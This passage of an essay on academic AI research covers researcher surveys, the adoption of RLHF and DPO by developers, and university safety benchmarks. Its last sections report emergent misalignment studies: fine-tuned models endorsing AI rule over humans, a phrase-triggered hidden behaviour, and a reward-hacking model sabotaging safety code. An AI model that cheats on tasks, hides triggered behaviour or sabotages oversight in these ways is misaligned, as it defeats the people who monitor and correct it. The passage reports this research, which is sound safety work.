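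These cases count against confident predictions of mass replacement, which often came from leading figures in deep learning. The cases are a less certain guide to what comes next. Software that reads scans took over one task within a job, whereas the Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can deliver a whole project. If agents take on whole projects at low cost, earlier technologies that left people to do the rest may be poor precedents.

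Mathematics provides some evidence for slow diffusion. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but expected uses to follow once mathematicians had understood the new ideas in them. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release with the much-mocked sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Marcus observed that the Riemann proof hardly moved Anthropic's share price, and that current AI was not profitable enough to justify what companies spend on it. That is a safer claim than two he had made earlier. In July 2024 he forecast in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out", and in September 2025 he argued in *How to Rethink A.I.*, in The New York Times, that the luck of scaling had begun to run out. A few months after the New York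 Times article, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster than before.

Narayanan thinks his framework will hold until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. This excludes the case that worries safety researchers most, so a government that accepted his whole argument would still need to know how likely such a discontinuity is. Narayanan expects delays outside the laboratory even in that case. Clinical trials, for example, can take 10 to 15 years no matter how clever the drug's designer is.

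### How much text a child needs

One of Marcus's complaints from 2018, that deep learning needs too much data, still applies almost as strongly. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

LeCun has an answer to this comparison, although it also serves his case for world models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry around 2 million bytes a second, which makes

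$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

roughly as much as all the text that a large model reads. On this view children are not especially economical learners, and simply get most of their data through their eyes. But children who are born blind learn to talk too, from about as many words as other children hear, so vision can't account for most of the difference. Evolution may account for some of it, since a baby's brain does not start from random weights.

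Models have improved a great deal at a separate skill, learning a new task from a few examples. François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test called ARC in 2019 to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the puzzles in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on ARC's public examples, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power.

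Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has long argued that good scores can hide shallow reasoning. In 2025, she and her colleagues examined how models achieve such results, using a simpler set of puzzles and asking for the rule as well as the answer. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on accidental features of the examples more often than people's did. This resembles the result of the 2019 HANS test, though the models now perform much better.

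The gap in training data is also a problem that universities can afford to work on. In BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, which a single group can do on its own machines.

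## Since 2022: How beliefs about deep learning affect the choice of research problems

A researcher who thinks language models need far too much text can work on the problem cheaply by entering BabyLM. Her choice also depends on the need to publish, satisfy a supervisor and find a job. Three surveys recorded what academics thought about deep learning between 2022 and early 2025. Michael and colleagues asked authors in natural language processing (NLP) for their own views and for guesses about their colleagues' views. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked people in several fields whether language models are intelligent and what their own research was for. AAAI polled its community for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research.

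| Survey | Dates | Respondents | From academia | How they heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | 327 | 73% | Twitter, mailing lists, a conference, personal emails |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 303 | 79% | Research mailing lists, Bluesky, LinkedIn |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 | 67% | Through the association |

None of these surveys used a random sample. In the NLP survey, 37 percent of respondents came through Twitter. Højer and colleagues could not count how many people saw their invitation, and 86 people began the survey but did not finish it, many of them stopping when the questions turned from their jobs to the meaning of intelligence. AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and just over 55 percent answered the questions about reasoning, while 31 percent answered those about robots and other AI with a body.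 The AAAI survey's most quoted figure, about AGI, therefore probably comes from fewer than 475 people, those most interested in AGI.

### Overestimating colleagues' faith in scaling

Michael and colleagues asked whether scaling up existing techniques with any computing power and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17 percent agreed, but on average respondents predicted that 47 percent would. This was the largest gap in the survey between predicted and actual agreement. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as grammatical trees, and respondents underestimated how common that opinion was.

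The statement about scaling is extreme, so a respondent could reject it and still expect scaling to go a long way. The predicted figure of 47 percent is also hard to interpret. Respondents chose one of five ranges (0 to 20 percent, 20 to 40 percent and so on), and the average uses the midpoint of each, so random choices would have averaged about 50 percent. The guesses varied widely, so the 47 percent may mean that people had little idea what their colleagues thought, rather than that they all thought the field was evenly divided. Respondents who were completely sure of their predictions had the largest average error.

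Ignorance of this kind can still steer a young researcher. Suppose a student wants to write a paper on building grammar into a translation program, and two of three reviewers must support it. Suppose also that a reviewer will support it if he doubts that scaling is enough. If a share $p$ of the field has that doubt, the chance of at least two sympathetic reviewers is

$$p^2(3-2p).$$

If a student believes the average prediction, she will put $p$ at 0.53 and her chances at 54 percent. With the survey's actual figure, $p$ is 0.83 and her chances are 92 percent. Real reviewers consider much besides their general outlook, but the difference is large enough to make someone choose another topic. The mistake can also perpetuate itself, because colleagues cannot learn how common a view is from papers that nobody writes.

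Respondents predicted each other's views on AGI much more accurately. Fifty-eight percent said that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents had predicted a similar split. A student who avoided AGI safety in 2022 because she expected nearly half of her colleagues to think it unimportant was therefore right, and better information about their opinions would not have encouraged her.

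### Expecting AGI and caring about it

Seventy-four percent of the people who called AGI a priority also thought recent large models were significant steps toward it, compared with 37 percent of the rest. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, so two respondents could disagree about progress because they had different machines in mind.

Seeing AGI get closer may not be enough to make researchers take it seriously. For 100 typical respondents, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

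| | Saw significant progress toward AGI | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Called AGI a priority | 43 | 15 |
| Did not | 16 | 26 |

Of the 59 who saw progress, 73 percent called AGI a priority, compared with 37 percent of the other 41. Swapping the two questions barely changes the percentages from the earlier ones. The figures are equally consistent with seeing progress making people care about AGI and with caring about AGI making people readier to see progress. A third factor, such as having read a lot of science fiction or working beside people who train large models, could also produce both answers.

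The 15 people in the top right corner were unimpressed by recent models but still thought their field should study AGI. They are relevant to whether doubt keeps academics from safety research, and they made up about a quarter of those who called studying AGI a priority.

### What researchers say they are trying to build

Researchers who think a topic should be a priority for the field may not work on it themselves. Højer and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking respondents about their own research goals. Respondents could choose several goals, and 72.5 percent chose adding to scientific knowledge, 58.1 percent chose making useful technology, and only 16.2 percent chose creating technology that meets their own notion of intelligence. Those who chose this last goal were more likely to call current language models intelligent, as 29 percent of all respondents did.

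The statistic for this link is Cramér's V, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when one answer fully determines the other. In a sample of $n$ people,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from what unrelated answers would give, and $k$ is the number of options in whichever question has fewer. Højer and colleagues found a V of 0.208 for current systems and 0.216 for future systems based on similar technology.

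Values of this size usually count as small, but they can reflect a noticeable difference between groups. The survey recorded four levels of agreement, which can be simplified to agree and disagree. Of the 296 people who answered the question about goals, 48 wanted to build intelligent technology. If 24 of them (half) called current systems intelligent and 62 of the other 248 (a quarter) did, V would be 0.20. However, 62 of the 86 people who called current systems intelligent would have other goals, so a researcher's opinion of language models would, on its own, be a poor guide to what the researcher was trying to do.

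The link may also come from the wording of the question. Someone who sets a low bar for intelligence is more likely to call both ChatGPT and whatever they are building intelligent. Højer and colleagues found that people with different goals did not differ significantly in which criteria for intelligence they thought relevant, such as reasoning or the ability to generalise. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because two people can both require reasoning and disagree about how much is enough.

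Respondents' discipline predicted their opinions better than their goals did (V = 0.270). About 86 percent of computational linguists denied that current systems are intelligent, while around 45 percent of cognitive scientists said they are. Computational linguists know a great deal about how these systems handle language, but they also have more to lose than most if a network trained on raw text makes their methods unnecessary. The survey can't show how much their answers reflect expertise and how much they reflect self-interest.

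Views also differed by seniority: about 77 percent of senior researchers disagreed that current systems are intelligent, while 48 percent of postdocs and 56 percent of students agreed that they are. The senior researchers may have learned caution from earlier booms, or the students may have entered the field because language models impressed them. The statistical evidence is modest (V = 0.164). A link that strong would appear by chance in about one of every 30 tests, and the survey tested many links. If the difference is real, skeptics have more influence than their number alone would give them, because senior researchers sit on hiring committees and grant panels.

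### Doubt among AAAI's respondents

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the best-known result of the AAAI survey, that 76 percent of respondents said scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. "Current approaches" covers more than language models, so this doubt is broader than the one about scaling in the NLP survey. The respondents also belong to a society with a long tradition of symbolic AI.

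Other answers help explain what they thought was missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent said a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, though it is unclear what "half symbolic" means for a language model that sometimes calls a Python interpreter. About 77 percent thought it very important to integrate learning with reasoning techniques. But only 37 percent said a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, so most did not reject language models merely because the models don't guarantee correct results.

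Skeptics have used doubts like these to argue for a different research agenda. Jensen and colleagues used roundtables to help prepare their white paper on alternatives to scaling. The first was with AAAI's fellows, its most distinguished members. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM argued that concentrating on deep learning hides whole problems, such as resolving conflicts between agents with different values, and that public funders should pay for the work companies don't want to support. These skeptics explicitly link their beliefs to the agenda they favor, but their recommendations show only what they would like others to study.

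The AAAI panel devoted separate chapters to the diversity of AI research and to the role of academia. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, wrote in the introduction that researchers were moving to companies for hardware, which raised questions about the purpose of academic AI research and how universities could keep students. In their chapter on safety, Conitzer and Russell said academia has a natural role because it owes nothing to shareholders. They left open whether universities need much larger computing budgets, and whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest.

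### Why researchers choose work they find dull

Interviews can show how researchers arrive at a topic, which surveys of their opinions do not. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. They sought participants who varied in seniority and subject, and asked them to suggest others. This kind of sample can reveal reasons for a choice but not how common each reason is.

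The interviewees described a cycle in which researchers take a breakthrough such as BERT and apply it to one task after another. Most thought little of this work and called the ideas obvious, but they did it anyway because it usually succeeds and gets cited. One joked that the quickest way to find such papers among their own was to sort by citation count. Some had done this work early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed.

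Once the easy results run out, researchers get more credit for studying the method's flaws, such as its biases or how much data it needs. This makes it harder to infer researchers' beliefs from their publications. A series of papers on the failures of language models may appear because the easy successes have already been published, even if nobody has become more skeptical.

More senior researchers also seem freer to follow their convictions. A mid-career researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that graduate students could "push numbers" while mid-career researchers did interesting work. Together with the survey by Højer and colleagues, this suggests that the researchers with the most doubts are also best placed to act on them. Students have fewer doubts and more pressing reasons to use whatever method currently works.

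Some interviewees blamed peer review. One said that anybody who tries to break with the dominant approach gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Another knew linguists who had left NLP because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning. More interviewees blamed the field's growth. The number of people publishing at its main venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, so junior researchers now write many of the reviews. An unfamiliar idea also takes longer to assess than a higher score on a familiar test.

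Older interviewees traced the importance of scores to DARPA, the US defence research agency. It had once given "patient money" with no fixed deliverables, but one interviewee recalled that after Anthony Tether became director in 2001, the agency wanted measurements every year. Some thought this left too little funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks before 2011. Others welcomed benchmarks because they helped people compare methods and drop elegant ones that didn't work. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based on interviews and computational analysis, dates the change in how AI researchers judge progress to the 1980s, when disappointing results had led funders to cut back. If both accounts are right, judging methods by their scores first held neural networks back and later led nearly the whole field to adopt them, because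 it rewarded whichever method scored best, regardless of what researchers believed about its future.

Convenience has a similar effect. Gururaja and colleagues heard that researchers used to write their own software but now choose methods partly by how easily they run on shared software. A panellist at an event held by the Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computing researchers, said that people naturally join bandwagons and that funding agencies then turn them into bubbles.

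In the NLP survey, about 72 percent of respondents thought the field focused too much on scaling up models. If beliefs alone determined what people worked on, a majority that large would have corrected the imbalance. These accounts help to explain why it didn't, since each researcher may have had good reason to keep using large models while wishing that everyone else would use them less.

### Does a shortage of computing power cause doubt?

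If lack of access to large models were a major cause of skepticism, researchers at companies should have much more faith in current methods than academics do.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides a rough test of whether researchers' beliefs about deep learning are related to the problems they work on. Field emailed a survey on AI risk to 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. He asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

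So people in industry were, if anything, slightly more doubtful than academics. This counts against the idea that envy of computing power explains academic skepticism, and suggests that doubts about AGI are common among machine learning researchers in general. But the evidence is weak, because the reported averages are consistent with groups of only 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers, and many industry researchers don't work at a frontier developer or have access to its computing power.

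Employment appears to influence views about companies. In the NLP survey, 82 percent of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of respondents in industry. But this difference may exist because people who dislike corporate influence stayed at universities.

None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so none can show whether researchers changed their minds before they changed topics. A funder could learn more by giving out computing power by lottery among qualified applicants, and asking winners and losers about their beliefs and projects before the draw and two years later. If the winners became more optimistic about scaling, access to computing power would be affecting their beliefs. If they changed projects but kept their opinions, the cost of computing power would have been holding them back.

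Existing evidence suggests that researchers' beliefs about deep learning have a modest effect on which problems they choose, that publication and hiring incentives have a larger one, and that cost rules out some problems regardless of belief.

### Does doubt draw researchers away from severe risks?

Field's survey contains the most direct evidence that beliefs about deep learning affect the choice of research problems. He found that respondents fell into two groups, one that regarded AI as a tool its users can always switch off and one that expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group thought catastrophic risks were overstated and knew less about safety research. Across the sample, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Among academics, 70 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives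 a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with such ideas contributes to low concern. But low concern could easily cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who thinks AGI is remote has little reason to read about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers from a single fellowship on AI risk, which strengthened the pattern. And experts who don't know a term may still understand the idea, as 41 percent of the same experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. Field did run a better test of cause and effect, randomly assigning each person one of four texts about AI and asking about their beliefs before and after reading. However, with about 28 people per text, the test could reliably detect only large changes of opinion, and people who change their opinion may not change their research.

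In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 percent called AGI too distant to worry about, so at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an attack on a power grid.

The NLP survey has a similar overlap. Thirty-six percent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, about twice as many as believed the strong claim for scaling. A system does not have to be intelligent to cause a disaster if somebody puts it in charge of something important. Women were less likely than men to think that a model trained only on text could understand language (37 percent versus 58 percent), but more likely than respondents overall to think such a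 catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that the women's greater concern reflects pessimism about how people manage dangerous technology, given the harm it already does to some groups.

Although 70 percent of respondents to the AAAI survey opposed a pause in research until safety mechanisms exist, The Decoder reports that 82 percent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77 percent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

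Doubt may have more influence on which risks researchers study. In the AAAI chapter on ethics and safety, the most common concerns were misinformation (75 percent), privacy (59 percent) and responsibility (49 percent). Most of the chapter's percentages fit a base of 160 people, about a third of the full sample, so they reflect the opinions of those interested enough to answer. Existing systems already cause misinformation and privacy problems, and people can work on these without expecting the systems to become much more capable.

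Skeptics have produced good safety research of this kind. Someone who suspects that a high score overstates what a system can do has a reason to look for cases where it fails, and much of the work on reliability began with that suspicion. Safety specialists value testing too. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research by how much they would reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Six of the ten areas that the 53 respondents rated highest concerned better tests of dangerous abilities. Few people rated each area, and the top one, predicting how abilities emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance. Monitoring AI agents, which also came near the top, had nine. Most of the researchers invited had written papers in the areas on the list, so they had reasons to favour practical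 work like their own.

But the tests a skeptic designs may differ from the ones these specialists want. To test an AI agent that repairs software, a researcher who doubts its competence might give it the same fault ten times and count how often the repair fails. A researcher who worries about its goals might let it discover that it could switch off the program monitoring it, and see whether it does. Somebody convinced that language models can't plan has little reason to build the second test, and would probably dismiss a bad result as an accident. A university could afford either test. Where skepticism has held back safety research, the reason is more likely to be a lack of experiments of this second kind than a general lack of interest in safety. The surveys don't count experiments, so this is only a plausible inference.

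All of these surveys came before AI systems began to settle famous mathematical problems, so the shares of skeptics they report may now be badly out of date. If many skeptics have since changed their minds, the projects they choose over the next few years will be a better test of whether beliefs affect research choices than any of these surveys.

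## Since 2022: Which academic safety research frontier developers use

Developers are free to ignore academic safety research. When they do take notice of a result, the evidence has four levels of strength. The weakest is a citation by the company's researchers, followed by tests of the result on the company's own models, and then its adoption in training or checking a product. The strongest and rarest is a record that the result changed a decision, which usually means that the company wrote down the alternative it rejected.

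### Learning from human feedback

The technique that turned text predictors into chatbots began at universities. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin trained programs using a person's ongoing signals of approval. A few years later Riad Akrour and colleagues in Paris asked a person which of two attempts at a task was better, and inferred a reward from the answers. A group at Oregon State University designed a similar method using short clips. All of this work was small in scale. The Paris group's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, and the researchers chose the features that the reward could depend on by hand.

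Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep learning at OpenAI and DeepMind. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to give each clip a reward $r$ that predicted their choices, using a formula that two statisticians had published in 1952:

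$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

A second network then learned by trial and error to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a hand-written reward formula.

Christiano and colleagues documented their debt to universities unusually well. They wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as the Paris group's, and they described it as a special case of the game between human and robot that Berkeley's center had published a year earlier. They claimed the scale as their own contribution. Their stated motives included the worry that a machine might pursue the wrong objective, so both their work and the university work it drew on were safety research.

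In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its answers to train the reward network. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to score well. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that the imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and PPO took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) GPT-3's original training had taken 3,640, so these two stages together used less than 2 percent as much computing. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, with nearly the same procedure.

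Developers clearly adopted this line of research. Nobody can show that they would have missed the idea without Akrour or Knox, since asking people which answer they prefer is an ordinary idea. How much its adoption helped safety is also disputed. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on what companies keep to themselves, uses human feedback as its example of work that is hard to classify. Researchers meant it to align models with people's wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which paid for more powerful models.

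### Direct preference optimization

PPO is awkward to run because the language model has to keep generating new answers during training, a second large network has to score them, and the process is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to drop both the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning. All six authors were at Stanford, and one of their grants came from the Office of Naval Research, which had also funded Rosenblatt's perceptron.

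Their method, DPO, starts from the goal that PPO pursues, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the original model. Mathematicians already knew the exact solution. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

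where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the penalty for drifting, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The 1952 formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers follow the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a program can compute directly from the model's own probabilities. It uses the log-ratio of an answer,

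$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen. Logarithms are natural ones, so $\rho(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less so. Each example consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that somebody preferred and the answer $y_l$ that they rejected. Its loss is

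$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of $\ell$ over all the examples.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the preferred answer about 7.4 times as probable as before (a log-ratio of +2) and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable (a log-ratio of −1). The number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(2-(-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is $-\log 0.574$, or about 0.55. The table compares this with three other cases.

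| Log-ratio, preferred answer | Log-ratio, rejected answer | Number inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The first row is the untrained model. In the third row, the model has learned the preference backwards, and training pushes harder on such examples. In the last row, the loss is as low as in the second, even though the preferred answer has become *less* probable. This is a weakness of the formula, which depends only on the gap between the two answers. The lost probability may go to a third answer that nobody has judged.

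Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's better than human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. Human judges who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. The researchers did not test safety separately, and they argued for DPO on the grounds that it works as well as PPO and is much simpler.

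### Who uses it, and why

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that it took until about autumn 2023 for people to find data and settings that made the method work. It then spread quickly among developers who publish their methods.

| Model and developer | Date | How it used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, Mistral | December 2023 | After imitation of model answers |
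| Llama 3, Meta | July 2024 | In each of six rounds of training |
| Tülu 3, Allen Institute for AI | November 2024 | Between imitation and reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3, Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | The same order, with written-out reasoning |
| LFM2, Liquid AI | November 2025 | Adjusted for the length of answers |
| Nemotron 3, NVIDIA | December 2025 | Combined with a related method |

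Meta's adoption of DPO is the best-documented case. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) shows that Meta used PPO to train Llama 2. Meta tried PPO and similar algorithms again for Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Fourteen months after the Stanford paper came out, Meta had compared DPO with the alternative and recorded why it switched, which is evidence that the paper changed its decision.

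Meta kept $\beta$ at 0.1 but changed the loss in two ways. It excluded the formatting markers that occur in both answers, because the loss was pushing the probability of the same markers up and down at once, and models started to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. It also added a term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, which works against the problem in the last row of the table above.

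Developers still use DPO. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from September, and *Limite 1B* (2026), from November, both describe a DPO stage. For Limite 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, that stage was a single pass through about 18,000 preference pairs. Developers also use DPO for image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten reports on leading image generators and found that their developers had settled on DPO combined with a form of reinforcement learning.

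There is less evidence that developers use DPO for frontier language models. Lambert and Timbers reviewed the published training recipes of 2026, such as those for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5, and DPO is not a named stage in any of them. Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each subject and then train one general model to learn from all of them. Lambert thinks that DPO leads to a solid model "but not to the best model", and that companies with enough engineers get better results from other methods. OpenAI has let customers use DPO to adapt its models since December 2024. Whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use it for their own flagship models is not public.

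DPO is the clearest case of companies adopting a method from a university. Its inventors recommended it as simple and light on computing, and Meta cited its computing requirements and performance. Neither compared the safety of the resulting models, and nothing in the record suggests that DPO spread because it was safer. DPO teaches a model whatever preferences the training data contain. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which a version of Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed up after the reinforcement learning that followed. Much of the increase came from the 125,000 training pairs that the developers had generated by treating a large model's answers as preferred and a tiny model's as rejected. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced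 less sycophancy.

A method that needs no reinforcement learning also helps safety research indirectly, whatever Meta's reasons were. It lets a university group train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or deliberately train an unwanted behavior into a model and study it.

### University tests in system cards

It is easier to trace a developer's use of a benchmark than of a training method, because developers normally publish the benchmark's name and the score. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported results on BBQ, a test of social bias from New York University. BBQ asks questions about two people from different groups, such as which of them is bad with technology, when the text doesn't contain the answer. The right response is that there isn't enough information, and a model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype. The same card includes Cybench,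 which a Stanford group assembled from computer security competitions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, used StrongREJECT, a Berkeley test of whether a model's safeguards hold when people try to bypass them.

These count as tested in the sense that the companies ran them on their own models before release. Releases that a university benchmark delayed are harder to find. By Opus 4.6, Claude solved nearly all of Cybench, and Anthropic wrote that such tests could no longer track its progress. BBQ's inclusion in the card also shows how hard it is to separate a company's adoption of a test from its hiring of researchers. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote BBQ, complained in 2021 about tests on outdated models and later moved to Anthropic.

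University tests of ability are at least as prominent in system cards. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes from New York University, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software, comes from Princeton. Companies have an obvious reason to publish these scores, which can help promote their models. Humanity's Last Exam, another well-known test, looks academic but came from a nonprofit and a company.

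Frontier developers don't use most safety benchmarks, and some would be hard to run if a company tried. For *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected the 31 benchmarks they could find from the two years after ChatGPT's release on three topics: invented facts, attempts to get round safeguards, and hidden instructions in a model's input. Two doctoral students spent more than 220 hours installing and running the code, allowing up to four hours to set up each benchmark.

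Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39 percent) ran without changes. Chu and colleagues conclude that the other 61 percent need modification, but this overstates the problem, because their own figures imply that nine ran after repairs, three did not run at all and seven had no code to run. Even nine is enough to matter, because if two laboratories repair the same benchmark differently, their scores may not be comparable, and a reader of a system card would not know. Only 6 percent of the benchmarks came with any ethical guidance, although several contain harmful material.

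Chu and colleagues also examined which benchmarks other researchers pick up. A benchmark's citations per day correlated most strongly with the standing of its best-known author, at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Benchmarks whose code ran got more citations than those with no code, but neither tidy, well-maintained code nor a co-author from industry made a detectable difference. The study measures influence by citations and by bookmarks on the software site GitHub because, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody keeps a record of which benchmarks people actually use. Their ranking could therefore look quite different from a ranking by use inside companies.

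### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and seven co-authors reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect that the companies had apparently not noticed in their own products. They used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train the model on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Nothing in the data was about ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, for instance that humans should be subject to AI, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the figure for the trained model was about 6 percent.

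They named this emergent misalignment, and two controls made the finding convincing. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, as did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the effect, which depended on the assistant apparently deceiving someone. In a further experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model.

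Whether this is an academic result depends on how papers are classified. Sorting them only into universities and companies would miss the nonprofit and government contributions to this one. The senior author, Owain Evans, runs Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and received one of the first FLI grants in 2015. Other authors were at University College London, Warsaw University of Technology, the University of Toronto and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Nature* published a version in January 2026.

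The companies responded quickly. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law and car repair as well as with code. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger as the model became misaligned. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the misalignment. OpenAI suggested monitoring such patterns during training as an early warning, but has not said publicly whether it does so.

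That November, Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, of the kind Anthropic uses in real training, also became misaligned elsewhere and sabotaged code for a safety project in 12 percent of attempts. The remedy closely resembles Betley's second control. If the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, the model still cheats there, but the wider misalignment falls by 75 to 90 percent. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Two papers on it had appeared the month before, one led by Daniel Tan, a co-author of Betley's, and the other written by people working with Anthropic. Anthropic said it had begun to use the technique in training Claude.

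In this case, a finding from outside the companies led one of them to change how it trains its main product within nine months, for safety reasons. As in other cases, the causal claim is uncertain, because Anthropic's researchers were already studying cheating and might have found the remedy on their own. But the timing and the overlap of people make it less likely that their own work fully explains the change.

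### From the visual cortex to Claude

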